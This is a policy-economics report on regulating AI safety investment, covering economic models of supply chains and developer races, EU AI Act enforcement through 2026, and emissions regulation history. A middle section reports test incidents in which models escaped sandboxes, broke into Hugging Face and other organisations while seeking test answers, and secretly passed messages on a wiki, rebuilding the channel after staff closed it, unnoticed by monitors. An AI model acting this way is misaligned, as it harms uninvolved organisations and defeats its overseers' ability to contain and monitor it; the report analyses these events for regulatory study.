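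The ranking does not transfer easily to AI. An emissions price works well in the model because power companies can respond at once by burning gas instead of coal, and customers can use less electricity. If AI developers have no good method for preventing some kind of harm, they can only pay the charge, restrict the product or do the research. Fischer and Newell say that research policy probably matters more where deep emissions cuts depend on breakthroughs, which their model leaves out. Rehse, Valet and Walter believe that AI safety is such a case. Regulators can also measure carbon dioxide in tons, but they have no comparable unit for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon.

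### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may damage an agency's reputation by giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data and giving the model more safety training.

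The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee separately with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, which benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. Tsoy also considers a provider that is liable for accidents and gets similar results.

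A firm balances the cost of accidents against the cost of data. Tsoy assumes that accidents become rarer as training data grows, in line with the scaling laws that researchers have measured for language models. The amount of safety data that a firm wants in total is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents, b is how much a lack of data adds to the firm's costs, A is how strongly those costs affect its profit, and λ is the price of a unit of data. The firm subtracts whatever the provider's training is already worth to it and buys the rest.

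Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, so the firm wants 100 units. The provider's data is less relevant to travel bookings than the firm's own, so Tsoy raises the provider's amount to a power below one, here 0.5. If the provider has 400 units, they are worth 20 to the firm, which adds 80 of its own. If the provider has 900 units, they are worth 30, and the firm adds only 70. The total stays at 100 until the provider collects more than 10,000 units.

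The provider may invest too little because it negotiates fees after it has already spent the money. Each firm then bargains for part of the benefit, so the provider does not recover the full value of its training. If the provider charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power and faces firms that also invest in safety, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they negotiate separately.

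The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot attracts customers from rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. This does not show that they invest too much for the public, since Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers gain from the products, but not the harm that accidents do to consumers.

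In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard for the firms' finished products changes nothing if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher standard raises safety, and the provider never responds by investing less. A minimum standard for the provider never lowers total safety, but the firms may cut back as the provider does more. In the numerical example, the provider would have to collect over 10,000 units before the finished products became any safer, although the firms would save money before that. If either standard is too strict, firms may stop using the provider's model or the provider may leave the market.

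Fines for accidents increase b, and subsidies reduce the price of data. In the example, a fine that doubles b and a subsidy that pays half the price of the firms' data each raise total safety from 100 units to about 141. The fine lowers profits and may slow adoption, while the subsidy raises profits and uses public money. A subsidy to the firms increases the total only if they do some safety training themselves. If they leave it all to the provider, the subsidy has to go to the provider. A subsidy to the provider may also make up for the firms' failure to organise a joint payment, and the government could recover part of its cost by taxing the firms.

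Everyone in this model already knows how to make the product safer and only has to decide how much training to buy. There is only one provider, so no rival can copy its work. Tsoy's subsidy therefore corrects a bargaining problem between the provider and its customers, not the spillover that discourages invention. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The calculations also require the penalty for too little safety data to be fairly small compared with the value of the market. That assumption fits harms such as bad booking advice better than harms such as a biological attack.

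This restriction matters because competition rewards some kinds of safety more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition will make AI companies spend on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on catastrophic risks that may appear later. Tsoy's results could hold for the chatbot without applying to that research.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak minimum standards can reduce safety. In the simplest version of their model, one company builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety, a specialist adapts it and may make it safer, and the two share the revenue, which rises with safety. Each extra improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50 in an example where all costs and prices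 equal one.

Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the model's developer, to reach at least 0.49, which is below the product's current safety level. If the two companies share the revenue equally, the developer cuts its own contribution from 0.25 to nothing, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires in this way for every division of revenue that leaves both companies a share.

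Regulating both companies can instead increase both safety and profits. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would like to agree to this without a law, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A legal duty makes the promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies call for regulation.

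Tsoy does not find that standards backfire, and attributes the difference to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of direct competition between specialists. Laufer and colleagues' result therefore shows only that standards can backfire, and it applies mainly to governments that regulate just the uses of AI. The EU's duties under Article 55 fall on the companies that build the most capable models, which makes it harder for them to leave safety work to their customers. Both models assume that companies can buy more safety at a known cost, so neither tests whether a duty leads to inventions.

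### Races between developers

Companies competing to build the most capable model must each divide their money and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt every company, whoever caused it.

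As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

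This gives companies a selfish reason to want common rules. A company that slows down alone risks losing the race, whereas a rule that slows everyone protects all of them from the shared disaster. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that calls for regulation need not be purely public-spirited. The same logic could explain why the heads of several leading American AI companies supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the development of AI capabilities. But critics suspect that large companies want rules that keep out smaller competitors, and the model cannot be used to tell which motive is at work, since both would lead to the same public statements.

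The model also gives reason for caution about unrestricted subsidies. In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. When there are few competitors, the extra resources can still lower the risk, because companies use part of them for safety, but when there are many, the extra resources raise it. Even a grant reserved for safety research could let a company shift its own money from safety to speed. The tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed offers some protection against this, because a company qualifies only if its safety spending rises above the previous year's.

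Public money can also fund a government project that competes with private AI companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes under some conditions, partly because private companies respond by becoming more careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two companies could slow AI development without a law requiring it. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop its models, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. If the more advanced company's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can either race or keep capability in step with safety knowledge.

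Suppose that racing increases both companies' profits by 10% a year and carries a constant annual risk of disaster. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, keeping pace with it costs the companies five percentage points of profit growth, so together they do better by holding back once the risk exceeds 5% a year. If research speeds up safety progress to 80% of the maximum, holding back costs them only two points, and the threshold falls to 2%.

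A research subsidy that accelerated safety could make restraint more attractive, but each company may not choose what is best for the two together. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the risk of disaster is low, while at a high risk holding back is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels either can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Racing can continue when the risk is low enough, even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capability can. At intermediate levels, a rule might help simply by giving each company reason to expect the other to hold back. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress, which is an argument for disclosure duties even if those duties produce no research.

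*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that companies race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. The catastrophe hurts a company just as much if a rival causes it, so the loss cancels out when the company compares moving first with moving second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a company can watch its rival, respond and lower the danger by pausing. Whether fear of disaster restrains companies therefore depends largely on whether they can see each other's progress and whether one company's pause lowers the danger.

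In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release AI models rather than how fast they do research. Two companies each choose whether to release a model now or test it first and release it later. An early release reveals whether the model is safe, and a company can withdraw a model that proves unsafe. The first company to release gains a lasting advantage, for instance because data from its users improves its product.

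The advantage of releasing first can push both companies to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. When one company's model is safe, the other's probably is too, so a company that waits is likely to face an established rival. But similarity can also make companies wait too long. If tests are imprecise, each may wait for the other to release its model and discover the dangers at its own expense. A duty to delay release would reduce the harm from premature releases, but would make the problem worse when companies already wait too long.

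### Liability and delay when the harm is uncertain

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability a single company should bear. It is usually less than the full harm, because the company does not receive the full benefit of its product. They find that the company's decision matches society's interest when the ratio of uncompensated harm to liability equals the ratio of consumers' gains to profit. For example, if consumers gain 20 for every 10 of profit and a failure would cause 90 of harm, the company should pay 30, leaving 60 uncompensated. If it had to pay all 90, it would hold back some products that are worth releasing.

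The three firms in the worked example face a charge for the full harm because they decide only whether to adopt a safety method, not whether to release a product. When firms make both decisions, a single level of liability may not be able to get both right. This complicates Weil's plan to make liability the centrepiece of AI governance. Choi and colleagues also find that well-chosen liability does not by itself stop two competitors from releasing too early. They conclude that direct rules based on risk, such as the EU AI Act, may be justified because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of releasing first.

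Both calculations assume that somebody knows the likely harm. Choi and colleagues describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) in which the regulator and the developer disagree about that harm. A tax equal to the expected harm then does not produce the best outcome, because the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

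Other economists ask how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning about its risks. In a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), as Choi and colleagues summarise it, adoption should be slow at first and faster later. Gans (2025) examines proposals to delay AI until people fully understand its harms, and finds that the case for delay depends on how society learns about the harms and whether it can reverse them.

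A small example shows why those two conditions matter. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 10 a year, and a 10% chance of causing harm of 60 in its first year. A government can wait a year for a test that would reveal any danger, but it would forgo 9 in expected benefits. If withdrawing the system ends the harm, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 6 and is not worthwhile. If the harm continues at 60 a year for 20 years after withdrawal, waiting avoids an expected loss of 126 and is worthwhile. In either case, waiting a year has no benefit if no test can reveal the danger before people use the system.

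The value of a duty to delay or to test therefore depends on how good the tests are. Better testing methods make waiting more useful, and they are also a safety technology that companies can copy. This is a reason to fund research on testing even in a country that relies mainly on rules, because rules that require tests work better when the tests improve.

### Questions the models leave open

None of these AI models combines uncertain invention, rivals who can copy the result and the possibility of catastrophe, the three features that matter most for choosing between duties and research subsidies. Tsoy leaves out invention, as do Laufer and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh include catastrophe but assume that safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, whatever companies spend. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies can test a system or delay it, but they cannot do research that makes it safer.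 The case for using both instruments therefore still rests mainly on general economics and on models of clean energy.

A more complete model would still need figures from outside economics. In the example of the three firms, the research was certain to succeed. If it could fail, society would spend 60 on research either way and gain 120 from adoption only after a success, so the project would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 50%. Economists cannot derive from a model whether that chance is 10% or 60% for a particular line of interpretability research, or what share of the benefit the developer would keep. That share determines the subsidy in Fischer and Newell's rule. If licence fees let the developer keep everything, the right subsidy is zero, and if rivals copy the method at once, the subsidy may be most of the cost.

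## How companies and regulators have acted since the EU duties took effect

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so we can compare 16 months of conduct with the economists' predictions. For the first 12 months, the European Commission could not fine companies for breaching the duties. Its AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers sent information and officials pressed them to assess and reduce risks better. The Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" in the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to continue them, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

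### From dialogue to formal requests

The powers to demand information, examine models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. A further regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces, came into force eight days later. It sets out how companies must give officials access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it runs a case that may end in a fine.

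The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which looks like a mistake because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said one set of requests, about safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent guidance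 on how an outside evaluation should be done. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq and Euractiv, though Virkkunen later put the number at about 20. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Writing such a summary takes far less work than inventing a safety method, yet many companies had not done it a year after the duty began. Some of them may not have been late, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

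In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. The Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

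On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been looking for the answers to their test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity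 tests. A setup error at an outside testing partner had given Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulated one.

Outside researchers found a third case, in which OpenAI's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on an abandoned German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this in September and filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In October Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models.

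Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude entered bore some of the risk from tests they took no part in. The externality can therefore arise during testing, before a company sells a model.

### Whether the Act reaches models still in testing

The European Commission and several lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The lawyers cite the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Anselm Küsters for the German think tank cep, adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market, whereas the OpenAI model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters considers this gap structural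 because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. But the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

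People familiar with the planned investigations gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it refers to risks from development, but the recital on when the duties begin counts against it.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, was already on sale in Europe. Its provider therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents, and the argument does not depend on the exemption for that model. The argument is weaker for the breach as a whole, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an unreleased internal research model.

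These readings of the Act would encourage different research. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped and done harm in the EU, it works much like liability. Developers have a reason to build better containment, but no extra reason to find out why a model tries to escape, as long as the containment holds. If the duty to assess risk also covers development, the Commission could object to a badly designed test even if no model escapes. That would put more pressure on companies to improve their methods, but it could also discourage useful tests. For example, a company has to let its model try to attack a network to learn whether it can, and the company may run such tests less often if each one can lead to an investigation. If the lawyers are right, the Act gives companies no direct reason to make testing safer until they release a model.

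It is also unclear which reporting deadline applied to the wiki incident, if any, because the Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm and nobody has shown measurable harm from the incident. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report. Küsters objects that the public knows about the Hugging Face breach only because two companies chose to disclose the details. He cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. A comparable body for AI could also spread knowledge of which safeguards fail, since companies have little reason to publish this themselves.

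### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter hardly applies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta signed none of it, saying that the Code was too restrictive and set Europe on the wrong path. The list includes no large Chinese developer such as Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

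Companies that did not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but Measure 4.2, the Code's condition for releasing a model, does not bind them.

### The AI Office's staff and access to models

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the whole safety team were divided among the roughly ten companies that received safety requests, each company would get about four people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

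Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office competes for such people with the companies it supervises, so it also draws on specialist safety firms and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

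Until August 2026, officials could examine a model only if the company let them. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had not made a similar offer for Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested that model, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The Commission can now require access. This matters because companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and officials who cannot test a model have little basis for challenging those criteria.

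Politics may limit how strictly the Commission enforces the duties. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years.

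Companies' expectations about enforcement affect which research is worth doing. A developer with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of at most €300 million. If it sees a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €30 million, which would not by itself justify a €50 million research project. At 50%, the expected cost rises to €150 million, enough to justify the project. This assumes that the project removes all risk of a fine, and it leaves out the possibility that regulators could order the developer to withdraw the model.

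A small office also has to choose which risks to pursue, and its choice may influence what companies research. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Touzet, who wants the Office to focus on the most capable models, suggested starting with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible incident has yet drawn attention to them.

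### Changes in documents

The best evidence on whether the duties increased safety investment would be companies' spending on safety research before and after August 2025. The Act does not require companies to publish these figures, and the full Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

The clearest change is in the safety frameworks that companies publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most risk management remained voluntary. The practice predates the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to produce one. The Code turned this practice into a commitment that a regulator can check, and specified what a framework must contain.

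Independent ratings changed little at first. The Future of Life Institute graded leading developers in July 2025, just before the duties applied, and again that December. The best overall grade was C+ both times. OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, but no company scored above D in either edition for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a small rise could reflect better documents rather than safer models.

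Compliance can also take resources that might have gone to research. Industry groups complain that the Act forces companies to hire lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later while companies finish their paperwork. That would give companies time to run more checks on a finished model, but hardly enough to invent a new safeguard.

### Changes in the use of known safeguards

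Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 this way in May and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent this way in July, both before the EU duties applied. The two companies may have been preparing for the law, but they were also following frameworks they had written earlier.

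Outside evaluation also predates the duties. An independent group tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The UK institute tested Mythos while EU officials were still asking for access, so that evaluation is hard to attribute to the EU duty. The Code might have led companies to commission more outside tests or to give testers better access, and the AI Office's August questions should help the office find out whether it did.

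After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The response was substantial, since two weeks of idle research is expensive for a company competing with other developers. The Commission's power to impose fines began at about the same time and may have contributed. But OpenAI would have had strong reasons to act even without any European law, because its models had just broken into another company.

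The duty to report incidents may have more effect here. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters after OpenAI's filing on the wiki that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned. A company that has promised the regulator a specific fix will find it harder to drop that fix when news coverage fades.

### The missing evidence of new methods

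Frameworks, content filters, outside tests, pauses and closer monitoring all existed before August 2025. The incidents suggest that some of these methods are not good enough. Küsters, drawing on a talk by two OpenAI employees, describes how separate test runs began to share results through an internal system. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this, and staff found it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. They closed the channel, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days.

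The models had hidden little, and some of their written reasoning appeared to recognise that their actions were illegitimate, but nobody could pick out those passages among millions of others. Suppose a company monitors a million test runs, ten of which involve a serious attempt to escape. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a thousand will be real. Reducing false alarms without missing real attempts is an unsolved research problem, and rivals could copy a published solution.

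A requirement to use state-of-the-art monitoring would not have prevented this failure if the best available monitors have the same weakness. A strict standard for acceptable risk might have prevented it by forcing OpenAI to stop testing or find a better monitor. The lawyers dispute whether the Act imposes such a standard before release.

An earlier case shows that an unenforced promise of research resources can achieve little. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team after its two leaders left. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded,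 because it didn't grow with the company's computing power. If that power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

The AI Act would not have required OpenAI to keep that promise. Even the Code's Measure 8.2, on resources for managing systemic risk, sets no minimum and may not cover long-term research.

In October 2026, more than a year after the duties took effect, Commissioner Virkkunen said that companies "are not investing enough time and resources" in testing their models, according to remarks reported in German in krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*. Virkkunen blamed competition, as economic models of races would predict. At the same conference, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that incidents could become more serious within a few years unless the industry did more. Virkkunen has an interest in justifying enforcement,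 and neither gave spending figures, but the regulator and a leading developer agreed that current effort is too low.

### Why the record cannot isolate the law's effect

The duties have been enforceable for four months, a very short time in which to produce inventions. A company that started a research project in response to the first information requests would probably have few results yet, and might not publish them.

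There is also no good comparison group, because the Act covers every major developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Meta did not sign the Code but still has to comply with the Act, so comparing it with the companies that signed would at best measure the effect of signing. Even that estimate would be unreliable, since a company that objects to the Code may have had different safety policies from the start.

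Companies also faced other pressures in these months. California and New York passed their own laws on advanced models in late 2025. According to Bertuzzi, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model based on Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. The incidents of July 2026 alarmed the public and the companies' own staff just days before the Commission's powers began, so comparing conduct before and after 2 August would mix the two effects. Models also became more capable throughout, which gives developers more risks to guard against whatever the law requires. These changes could make the Act look more effective than it is. A comparison starting in August 2025 would also miss any preparations companies made earlier, which would make the Act look less effective.

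The Commission can request information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. It could try to improve the evidence by asking each provider how many staff and how much computing power it has devoted to safety each year since 2024. A breakdown into compliance work, operating existing safeguards and research on new ones would be more useful than the total, because a company could double its safety staff and assign all the new people to writing reports.

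## Whether regulation produced safer technology in other industries

Governments have regulated power plants, cars and medical devices for much longer than AI, and economists have studied what companies invented afterwards. Most of the studies count patents by application year. Patent counts are a rough measure of invention because companies keep some inventions secret and a minor adjustment counts as much as a breakthrough.

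### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which harms lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas from a plant's exhaust, usually with limestone. The US government paid for research on controlling sulphur and also regulated emissions, so Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, could compare the two policies directly.

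London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926. The US government began funding research in 1955, but until the late 1960s inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year. From 1970, when Congress required national air quality standards, filings never fell below 76 a year.

Taylor and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in patents each policy could explain, using 1,237 patents granted between 1975 and 1996. The timing of new laws and standards, together with one serious bill that failed, explained 64% of the variation, and public research spending explained almost none. In a broader set of 2,681 patents going back to 1887, regulation explained 39% and research spending explained 4%.

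These percentages probably overstate the difference. The researchers counted a law as active in the years when they expected inventors to respond strongly to it, which gave them some freedom to fit the data that they didn't have with the spending figures. Much of what the public money bought also doesn't show up in patents. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for three prototype scrubbers at a plant in the Tennessee Valley Authority's system, and Taylor and colleagues call this test site key to the technology now in use worldwide. The EPA also funded a regular conference for power companies, equipment makers and researchers. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed strongly agreed that the conference was essential to developing scrubbers. Research funding produced few patents without a rule, but it seems to have been useful once there was one.

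Regulation also gave American power companies practice running scrubbers, which they had little reason to buy without a rule. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. In records from 88 plants, operating costs fell to 83% of their previous level each time the total amount of electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved over about 20 years, and by 1989 the best ones removed 95% of the sulfur dioxide.

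The strictness of the rules influenced what people invented. Under the 1971 standard for new plants, a company could comply by burning low-sulphur coal or cleaning its coal first. The 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, whichever coal they burned. Commercial coal cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur, so patents for it fell sharply and inventors turned to new kinds of scrubber. But the standard also gave power companies a reason to keep old plants running, and scrubber sales were lower than expected.

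Inventors also responded to rules they merely expected. Patents peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering a law on acid rain that did not pass. The law Congress passed in 1990 let companies trade emission permits, and many switched to low-sulphur coal. This destroyed the market that other companies had expected when they developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers.

Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) finds that the rules before 1990 led to patents that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but finds little evidence that those patents helped scrubbers remove more pollution. Patents from the 1990s, when companies could trade permits, did help. A likely reason is that a company that has to install a scrubber saves money if the scrubber is cheap, but gains nothing by removing more pollution than the law requires. Similarly, an AI developer that has to run a safety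 evaluation gains more from a cheaper evaluation than from one that finds more problems.

Taylor and colleagues warn against funding research but requiring no one to use the technology until it matures. They recommend combining public research with strict, flexible standards. Their warning applies most directly to proposals, such as Fox's and Arbel's, to offer incentives where strong AI rules look infeasible. It applies less to research grants in the EU, where companies already have legal duties.

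### Vehicle emissions

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a document from MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers. Lee Iacocca and other car executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

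Carmakers had preferred to modify their engines, but the emissions standards eventually forced them to adopt catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. About 30 years later, new cars had devices that could cut all three pollutants by more than 95%.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, collected 2,098 patents on emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of each car's control devices. Reaching the 90% cut in emissions cost about $746 per car.

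Patent applications rose in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around the time Congress tightened the standards in 1990. Higher device costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, but not in the years between. The estimated increase in patents for each unit of extra cost was about 20 times as large in 1970–73, when the law required the larger cut, as in 1990–93.

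The study has several weaknesses. The data begin in the year Congress passed the law, so they do not show how much companies were inventing before it. Lee and colleagues also assume that device costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, which makes the early response to costs harder to estimate. They control for the general trend in car patents but have no similar unregulated industry for comparison. They also cannot tell whether companies took the money for this work from other research. Companies could similarly meet an AI rule by moving staff from one kind of safety research to another.

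Both carmakers and their suppliers applied for more patents when emissions rules tightened. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) found that suppliers were important inventors in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took the lead. Because the law limited emissions without prescribing a method, companies tried different solutions. Honda and Chrysler redesigned their engines, while Ford and General Motors developed two kinds of converter.

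More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* examines car-industry patents from 2000 to 2016 and finds that fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards increased patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles, and that taxes also had some effect.

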